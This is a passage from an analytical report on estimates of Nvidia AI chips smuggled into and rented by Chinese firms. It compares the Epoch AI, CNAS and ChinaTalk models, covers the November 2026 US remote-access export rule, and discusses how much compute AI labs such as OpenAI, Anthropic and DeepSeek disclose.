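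The model makes an exception for April to July 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20. During those months, it allows about one vendor in a hundred to sell at a rate of 40,000 chips a year or more. The Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in the period. The newspaper's wider total of $1 billion implies an average price of about $42,000 per chip. At that price, Gate of the Era would have sold roughly 9,600 chips in a quarter, a rate of 38,000 a year.

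The last step accounts for chips that never pass through a seller a reporter could find. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of chips do pass through such sellers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. Dividing by 82% raises the example's lower figure from 118,000 chips to about 144,000, and its higher figure from 200,000 to nearly 250,000.

One reason for choosing such a high share is that middlemen were involved in every known diversion case. That is weak evidence, because middlemen are easier to discover when they look for customers. Grunewald gives an example of what one could miss by looking only at the visible market. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

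The calculation could also count some chips twice. If a distributor sells 500 chips to a broker, who sells them to a cloud company, both sellers can truthfully report 500 sales. Online listings could overlap in a similar way, since several sellers could be advertising the same servers. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The paper calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

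The estimate from the resale side is a total of about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Averaging the two sides

Epoch AI combines the two sides by taking a weighted average of a random draw from each, with somewhat more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That median is higher than a weighted average of the two medians would be, because the calculation averages the draws instead. The midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000 is 615,000, and the extra weight on diversion would bring an average of the medians below that.

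The earlier example shows how this happens. Suppose a draw from each side is equally likely to be 190,000, 600,000 or 1.5 million, so each side's median is 600,000. There are nine equally likely pairs of draws, with averages of 190,000, 395,000 (twice), 600,000, 845,000 (twice), 1.05 million (twice) and 1.5 million. The median of these averages is 845,000. It is above 600,000 because 1.5 million is much further from 600,000 than 190,000 is, so a high draw raises a pair's average by more than a low draw reduces it.

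The same example shows why the interval narrows. Each side has a one in three chance of giving 1.5 million, but the average reaches 1.5 million only when both do, which happens one time in nine. The same is true of 190,000.

This narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent. A rough reconstruction with independent draws and a 60% weight on diversion gives a median of 660,000 and an interval of about 290,000 to 1.5 million, very close to the published result. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval of 200,000 to 1.9 million.

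The truth is probably somewhere in between. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the list of resale evidence, though together they account for only about 9,000 H100e. Gate of the Era, whose sales raised the limit for large vendors, may have been selling servers from the Supermicro scheme, which would be a more serious overlap. Both totals also draw on some of the same newspaper investigations, and an error in the assumed mix of chips could make both too high or both too low.

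The top of the interval, 1.6 million H100e, is also doubtful. It implies about 1.1 million smuggled chips. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and roughly half of its data centre revenue comes from four or five very large customers that are unlikely to be smuggling. Smugglers would have needed to divert about 30% of the chips the other customers bought. The median of 466,000 chips would require about 13%, which is still high but more plausible. The model therefore seems to give too much probability to very high totals, even though the shared errors are a reason to widen the interval.

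The model's quarterly figures are less reliable than its total. For 2024, Epoch AI spread the annual estimate across the quarters in line with H100 production one quarter earlier. The steady rise during that year comes from this assumption, so it isn't evidence that smuggling was accelerating.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk models

The CNAS model simulates two ways of smuggling chips into China in 2024. In one, shell companies in several countries each buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, a real cloud provider acts as a front, buys large quantities directly from server makers or chipmakers, and sends some of them to China. The median estimate of the smuggled total is about 140,000 chips.

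These two routes first appeared in *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a forecast made before any of the large cases. Grunewald and Aird estimated that China-linked buyers could smuggle 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they tried to do it on a large scale and governments took no new countermeasures. Their 95% interval was 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000, which is well above the interval even though it spans a factor of more than a thousand. The forecast described the mechanism well, since Company-1's alleged purchases resemble the second route, but its estimate for that route was only 14,000 chips.

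ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table compares the models year by year, using figures that Epoch AI compiled, which differ slightly from the rounded ones that CNAS published.

| Year and model | Chips (median) | H100e (median) | 90% interval, H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 | 0.94 |
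| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 | 1.71 |

The models' estimates are closer when counted in chips than in H100e because they are based on different mixes of chips. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about 67% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and that the rest were mainly A100s, which count as about 0.32 H100e each. Epoch AI assumed that about 83% were H100s or H200s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed roughly equal numbers of Hopper and Blackwell chips, while ChinaTalk's figure of 1.44 H100e per chip implies that only about 30% were Blackwells, if the rest were H100s or similar.

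The medians from CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025 add up to 415,000 H100e, compared with 639,000 for the two Epoch AI rows. Converting the CNAS and ChinaTalk chip counts at Epoch AI's rates would raise their sum to about 498,000. The assumed chip mix therefore explains nearly 40% of the difference, and Epoch AI's higher chip counts explain the rest.

The evidence favours Epoch AI on the mix of chips for 2025. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme was sending B200s to China from April, and the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after model and the easiest to find. But both sources mainly cover the spring and summer, and Nvidia was still increasing its Blackwell shipments early in the year.

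ChinaTalk's published total is 452,000 H100e rather than 415,000 because it counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100e. It argued that smugglers have little reason to take risks for older chips, though they sometimes did, as the 400 A100s in the Florida case show. The interval around the total is probably too wide because its ends are the sums of the low and high ends for the two years. The interval around ChinaTalk's national total is probably too wide for the same reason.

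The three models share too many inputs to confirm one another. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is the CNAS median, and its simulation for 2025 resembles the CNAS one. Erich Grunewald co-wrote both the 2023 forecast and the CNAS paper. The resale side of Epoch AI's April model uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and their sales. The diversion side of that model is the most independent part, and its median is the closest to ChinaTalk's total.

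The best check from outside the models is the gap Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, because it doesn't depend on known cases or the number of vendors. If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, it would account for 14–27% of the estimated total of 660,000. That share is plausible for one route, but nobody knows Malaysia's actual share, so the trade figures can't show whether the total is right.

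### Removing one case

ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment, because the new allegations raised the lower bound of the simulation.

Megaspeed has a similar influence on Epoch AI's estimate. It accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the known cases, or 39%. Its share falls to about 29% after discounting, because the model includes a chance that none of the missing chips went to China. The model then divides what remains by the detection rate. At a detection rate of 25% and a reporting accuracy of 80%, each H100e in a known case adds 3.2 H100e to the diversion estimate.

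The table shows roughly what would happen if one case changed and all other assumptions stayed the same. It uses the same reconstruction as before, with a 60% weight on diversion.

| Assumption | Diversion median (H100e) | Combined median (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 530,000 | 660,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 375,000 | 560,000 |
| All 50,000 reached China | 685,000 | 770,000 |
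| No Supermicro case | 235,000 | 460,000 |

If Megaspeed were cleared of smuggling, the headline estimate would fall by about 15%, which is small compared with the width of the interval. The drop is limited because the resale evidence doesn't depend on the Megaspeed case. The Supermicro case affects the estimate more, and its effect may be larger than the table shows because some of the resale evidence could come from the same servers.

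Reports from November 2026 make it less likely that Megaspeed diverted no chips. The US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist that month. i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026) reports that the firms had listed this hardware in China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. Neither report proves that the hardware came from Megaspeed. If it did, the $270 million would represent about 8,000 chips at the average price of the missing ones. Raising the bottom of the model's range from zero to 8,000 would add only about 5% to the diversion estimate.

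The claim that Alice Huang helped bring 240,000 banned chips into China could affect the total far more. *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, from Tom's Hardware, says the chips were mostly H100s and H200s. 240,000 H100e is therefore a better starting point than the 420,000 we would get by assuming the Supermicro mix of chips, though any Blackwells in the shipments would raise the figure.

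Adding those chips to the April model as one more case would be a mistake, because they could be among the roughly 450,000 H100e that the model already assumes went undetected. At the model's usual reporting accuracy of 80% and detection rate of 25%, they would add about 770,000 H100e and more than double the diversion estimate. If the claim is true and doesn't overlap with the other cases, known smuggling rises from about 150,000 to 390,000 H100e. The total could still be 600,000, with a detection rate of 65% instead of 25%.

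The claim would therefore raise the bottom of the interval more than the median, because the total could not be 290,000 H100e if 390,000 had already been identified. That conclusion depends on two unnamed people, and some of the 240,000 chips may be Megaspeed's missing ones or may have arrived outside 2024 and 2025. As of mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Geopolitics of AI*, showed no revision of the April estimate.

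## Computing power rented in other countries

Chinese firms can also rent restricted chips that are kept outside China. A cloud company buys the servers, installs them in a data centre abroad and signs a contract with the Chinese firm, often for several years. The firm's engineers upload their code and data over the internet and run the job much as they would on their own machines. When a model has finished training, they download it.

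AI companies commonly rent computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes. Chinese firms could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. King (2026) writes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese customers, and that licences for the weaker H200 reportedly capped sales at 75,000 chips per customer. Rentals had no such cap and included Blackwells.

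Companies that rent computing power abroad can carry their data there instead of sending it over a network. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home.

ChinaTalk argued that network delays probably prevent Chinese firms from using rented chips for large training runs. A reader disagreed and seems to be right. During training, chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, so the distance to China hardly matters unless chips in Malaysia and China have to work together on one run. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending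 user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Those restrictions would limit what firms can do with rented chips, but firms could still train on other data.

### One cluster, three national totals

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. A company in Singapore owns the chips and rents them all to a Chinese firm.

| Method of counting | Malaysia | Singapore | China |
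|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| By owner | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| By user | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

All three rows are correct, and each adds up to 100,000, but taking different countries' figures from different rows causes errors. An analyst who counts Malaysia by location and China by user counts the cluster twice, while one who counts China by location and Malaysia by user leaves it out.

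It is easy to double-count rented chips when combining published figures, because Epoch AI's national totals count chips by where they are located, while ChinaTalk's total for China counts them by who uses them. Adding ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e to a location-based figure for Malaysia would double-count every chip that Chinese firms rent there.

Real rental arrangements can involve more than three countries. Nscale, a British cloud company, rented more than 2,000 B200s at a site in Norway to Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share sale nevertheless didn't mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. An analyst counting chips by user would therefore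 assign these to Singapore unless they traced Spring's parent company.

Ownership can be just as unclear. Before November 2026, renting chips to Chinese firms was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, the cloud company that US officials suspect of smuggling, was formally based in Singapore. But Grunewald notes that Alibaba, one of its customers, reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were in China. If Alibaba effectively owned the chips, a count by owner should assign them to China, and the legal basis for the rentals would also be doubtful.

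Megaspeed could also cause double counting within China's own total. A tally might credit all 136,000 of its chips to Chinese tenants, then count 50,000 of them again as smuggled because Nvidia's first audit didn't find them.

### How much Chinese firms rent

Reporters have described several large rentals besides Megaspeed's. In December 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. News reports in October 2026 said Tencent was renting 100,000 chips from Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia for about $7 billion over five years. Neither company has named the type of chip, according to *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle* (Downing, 2026).

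| Chinese user | Provider | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nscale | over 2,000 B200s | 5,000 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| Alibaba and others | Megaspeed | up to 86,000, the number found in the first audit | about 86,000 if H100s |
| Tencent | Oracle | 100,000 of unknown type | 100,000 if H100s, 250,000 if Blackwells |

The price of the Oracle deal is ambiguous evidence about which chips it covers. It works out at $70,000 per chip, or $1.60 an hour, which Downing puts at 43% below the standard rate for an H100. Newer chips normally cost more to rent, so the price suggests H100s or older chips. But Tencent's deal in Japan comes to only $80,000 per B200. If that contract also lasts about five years, a large customer can apparently rent B200s for not much more than Oracle is charging.

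The deals in the table total about 230,000 to 380,000 H100e. That excludes the cluster Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, which was the largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate.

ChinaTalk's figure of 1,026,000 rented H100e came from a simulation like the ones for smuggling. Its author set a range for each known project by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and used tender documents and news reports to set wider ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The simulation then multiplied the sum to allow for undiscovered rentals. That multiplier serves the same purpose as the detection rate in the smuggling models and is based on just as little data. The author had heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking small cloud companies for capacity, but didn't know how many of the companies had agreed.

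King tried to set a lower and an upper limit instead. The lower limit, about 670,000 H100e, covers rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left about 16 million. King then subtracted what American AI labs use, which left 11 million, and sorted through the smaller buyers, which reduced that to 9 million.

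The 9 million H100e is all the computing power available for commercial rent, so Chinese firms could use that much only if nobody else rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit, if the reports are accurate. Chinese firms would then be renting about 7% of the commercial supply, compared with 11% on ChinaTalk's estimate. Neither share seems implausible, given that these firms include some of the world's largest internet companies.

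ChinaTalk's second estimate provides another rough check. Nick Corvino derived it from China's needs, which he put at 2.8 million H100e. With about 1.8 million in China, roughly 1 million would have to be abroad. However, subtracting one uncertain total from another magnifies the errors. If China's real needs were 20% below the estimate, the amount left for rentals would fall by more than half, to about 440,000.

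By November 2026, Grunewald judged that smuggled and rented chips together made up almost half of China's compute. ChinaTalk's figures, mostly for the end of 2025, give a share of 52%. Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling and its count of the chips Chinese firms own would give about 62%. Grunewald's share may be lower because Huawei produced many chips in 2026, which increases the legal domestic part of the total. Rented chips probably provide more compute than smuggled ones, since even King's lower limit for rentals is slightly above Epoch AI's median for all smuggled chips.

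Rentals were also expected to grow quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a South China Morning Post article, gave a forecast of 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October 2026, before the US changed its rules.

Cloud companies have records that could replace much of this guesswork, but they don't publish them. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. King knows of no provider that gives the figure to the US government either. Until November 2026, providers had little legal reason to compile it. The Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made cloud companies verify their customers' identities, but ChinaTalk was still calling for the government to adopt it more than two years later.

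Even a provider willing to say whether Chinese firms use its chips might not know. A tenant can be a subsidiary with a non-Chinese name, as Spring was, or a reseller with Chinese customers of its own. In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that drew attention to the practice.

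### The rule of November 2026

US export rules had long applied to chips but not to their use over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in that opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014.

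That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them between or within foreign countries, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those under embargo include China and Hong Kong. Officials will decide on applications case by case.

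Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100e. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) used almost the same conversion for an earlier rule, treating 790 million TPP as roughly 50,000 H100s.

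About 300 B200s, enough to fill 38 ordinary eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold. ByteDance's rental in Norway, the smallest in the table above, is more than six times the threshold. The limit covers access at a single data centre or across "linked" ones, which share workloads and data as one system. A Chinese firm could perhaps stay under it by renting 700 H100e at each of many unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train a large model, but it might be good enough for running small ones.

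Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. This applies even if no Chinese firm will use the chips. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter, or whoever else makes the transfer, reports the transaction.

The exemption doesn't cover the first requirement. In the earlier example, a Singaporean company buying chips for Malaysia would need a licence both because of the destination and because of its Chinese tenant. Oracle could buy chips for the same site without the country licence if the transaction was reported, but new chips for a large Chinese customer would still need a licence. The reports should give officials a better count of chips by location and owner, though they may not show who rents them.

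Providers that already served Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses posts on a social network or products in an online shop. The exemption could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations. The same chips can usually train a language model too, so an inspector would have to know what was running on them to tell whether the exemption applied.

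### Supporters, critics and likely effects

The case for the rule is that controls on shipping chips achieve less if their target can use the same chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as treating remote access more like physical shipments. The rule itself cites the risk that advanced AI could help a rival develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed. Officials had already been studying rentals for months, so the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it.

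Morrison Foerster, a law firm with industry clients, considers the rule's account of the legal status of earlier rentals open to challenge, and suggests that companies comment on the threshold and how it combines linked sites. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Host countries may object too. While looking into the hard-drive story in 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions and that Nvidia servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. China's foreign ministry opposed "coercing other countries" to restrict their cooperation with China. Under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which will probably worsen that dispute.

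Another argument for allowing rentals is that they give the United States leverage over Chinese firms. A government can order a cloud company to cut off a tenant, but it can't repossess a chip in Shanghai. If Chinese firms rent less, they may buy more from Huawei or from smugglers, and the United States would lose that leverage. This argument depends on Chinese firms having alternatives. Huawei's chip production will limit those for the next year or two, so some firms that couldn't rent would probably have less compute.

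Nvidia had begun to restrict rentals before the rule. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers, while the black-market price of a rack of B300s rose to $2.8 million. The price rise is consistent with buyers turning from rentals to smuggled chips, though a general shortage could also explain it. If buyers are switching, some compute will move from the rented category to the smuggled one.

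Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story in which three unnamed people said that Chinese firms had also approached data centre operators about reserving capacity before the rule arrived. One large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so. Signing early may not have helped much, because the 90-day deadline applies to existing services too. But the stated penalty for missing the deadline concerns future exports, so a provider that doesn't plan to buy more American chips may have less to lose by keeping its Chinese tenants.

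The rule could make the remaining rentals much harder to count. When renting was legal, tenants had only commercial reasons for secrecy, and analysts could learn about projects from tenders, company filings and suppliers. A tenant without a licence now has a reason to hide behind a subsidiary or a reseller. The bureau requires data centres to check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, which should catch simple arrangements like Spring's but may miss a customer that has no Chinese owner and resells its capacity to a Chinese company. If reported rentals fall by half in 2027, actual rentals will probably have fallen by less.

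Some demand could also move to the United States. The licence requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't appear to cover chips that stay in an American data centre. A Chinese firm renting there would be easier for US officials to find, but outside analysts would still depend on the provider to disclose the rental.

### Whether to count rented chips in full

A rented H100 does as much work as an owned one, so an estimate of what Chinese firms can train this year should count rented chips in full, but only those the firms have reserved or are using. If chips that anyone can rent by the hour were counted for every country whose firms could rent them, the world total would include the same chips many times.

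Rented chips deserve less weight in an estimate of what China could rely on during a dispute with the United States. Much of the Southeast Asian capacity is under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but a contract doesn't protect the tenant from a change in US rules. One way to allow for this is to discount the rented part:

Expected compute = chips in China + rented chips × chance of keeping access

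With ChinaTalk's figures, a 50% chance of keeping access to rented chips gives an average of 2.3 million H100e (1.8 million plus about 0.5 million). That average could be misleading, because a single decision in Washington could affect most of the rentals at once. The outcome would then be closer to 2.8 million with access or 1.8 million without it than to 2.3 million, so publishing both totals is more informative.

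A Chinese firm that loses access to rented chips keeps any model it has already trained on them. Estimates of past training should therefore count rented chips for every month the firm used them.

Losing access would also increase the computing power available in the United States as China's fell, because the chips would go back to their owners. The five American giants owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. If they owned all of the roughly 1 million that Chinese firms rented, they had about 13 million left for themselves and their other customers, 4.6 times China's 2.8 million. A complete cut-off would leave them with 14 million, 7.8 times China's remaining 1.8 million. The actual change would be a little smaller, since some of the rented chips belong to companies like Megaspeed and Nscale.

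## What companies and governments do not disclose

Most AI companies don't say how much compute they use, even when they obtained all of it legally. American firms constantly rent chips from one another, and usually only the two parties to a contract know how many chips it covers.

### What American companies publish

OpenAI discloses more than most of its rivals. It said its data centres had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures are most likely IT power, and assumes that OpenAI added chips each year in the same mix as Nvidia sold them. That gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000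 and 506,000.

The best figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to between 1.1 and 1.3 million H100e, depending on how many of the chips were Amazon's Trainium2. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill suggests an even lower number. The bill was 42% of OpenAI's, which would mean about 730,000 H100e if both companies paid the same price for compute. But Anthropic probably had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips at two Amazon campuses, and it also rented many chips from Google, as well as Nvidia chips from its cloud providers. The memo's figure therefore seems closer to the truth than the one based on the bill.

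Google's capacity is harder to estimate because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't publish how many it has. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs provide almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million H100e wide, about twice the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

Even an accurate count of Google's chips wouldn't show how much computing power its AI lab, Google DeepMind, can use. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. DeepMind shares the other half with services including search, advertising and recommendations. The estimates below are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and its later work on chip users.

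| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | a little under 2 million | A guess that it gets slightly under half of Google's working chips |
| Anthropic | 1.1–1.3 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta's AI lab | about 1 million | A guess that it gets half of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Estimates of its sites in Memphis |

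The figures for DeepMind and Meta are much less certain than those for the other three. If DeepMind's share of Google's chips were 35% instead of nearly half, it would have less compute than OpenAI, and nothing Google has published rules that out.

Rental contracts can also change these figures suddenly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone made up nearly half of the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025.

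Outsiders also have to decide which company's total should include the chips that run one company's model on another's cloud. Microsoft uses its own chips when it sells access to OpenAI's models, and including them could raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. Epoch AI leaves them out but includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them, so the two totals cover slightly different things.

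Analysts sometimes know about a site but not who owns or uses its chips. In Epoch AI's list of large data centres, the DayOne campus at Nusajaya, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100e in April 2026 and a forecast of 490,000 for October, but no owner or user was listed. If a Chinese company rented the whole site, the forecast capacity would account for nearly half of the roughly 1 million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese firms rent abroad, while an American tenant would make no difference to China's total.

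### Training, research and serving users

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute between training models, doing research and serving users. This split affects how quickly a developer can improve its models. A firm that uses 80% of its chips to answer customers' questions has much less left for research than a firm of the same size that uses 30%, although it could move chips to research if it were willing to turn customers away.

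Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute and proposes that outside evaluators check such figures.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a fuller system in which each company would log every job with its chip type, chip-hours, user and purpose, then publish the share that went to improving AI capabilities. They warn that their basic version would not be robust if companies had a strong reason to cheat, for example by labelling research as customer service. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be much more accurate than present estimates for DeepMind, but companies would have to let auditors see their logs.

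### Anthropic's correction

Secrecy can make outside estimates too high as well as too low. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

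After the writer Ethan Mollick published an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic corrected him. It told him that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) reproduced.

Outsiders probably overestimated compute because they inferred it from how good the models were. If algorithms improve quickly, a company can build a better model without using more compute, and an analyst who doesn't know about the improvement will attribute the better model to more chips. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

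In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov responded to the statement by lowering his guess for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000. His estimate of the number of operations fell by more than half, but he also now assumed that Anthropic trained at 16 bits instead of 8, which takes about twice as much chip time per operation. He noted that because the statement covers only "most" of the models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations.

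The correction may not apply to other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, says Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers, though he can't see their data. If he is right, estimates for the others could be accurate or even too low.

A run of 10^26 operations does not imply that Anthropic has fewer chips than outsiders thought. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than 1.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would use less than 1% of what that fleet could do in a year.

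机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Kaplan's charts also include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. An estimate based only on released models would leave out the compute used for these three.

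Spending is a better guide to Anthropic's computing capacity than the size of its training runs. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 2.3 million H100e for the quarter. The $2 price is only a round number, and at $3 the same spending would rent about 1.5 million.

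### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

The best-known dispute about a Chinese company's compute arose because people treated the chips used for one training run as the company's entire stock. In December 2024, DeepSeek said in its technical report on V3 that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek wrote that this figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, but many journalists reported it as the cost of building the model from scratch.

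The claim about V3 is plausible, and anyone can check it roughly from the published model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 required about 340 trillion operations a second from each chip over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training phase. An H800 can do nearly 2,000 trillion at 8 bits, so DeepSeek needed only about 17% of the peak speed and would not have needed a secret cluster to train the model.

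In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, plus 10,000 older A100s. A US House committee used the total of 60,000 that April. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had said in January that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which would provide much more computing power than the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate. The table converts the SemiAnalysis estimate into H100e.

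| Chip | Number | H100e | Could Nvidia lawfully sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Yes, until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
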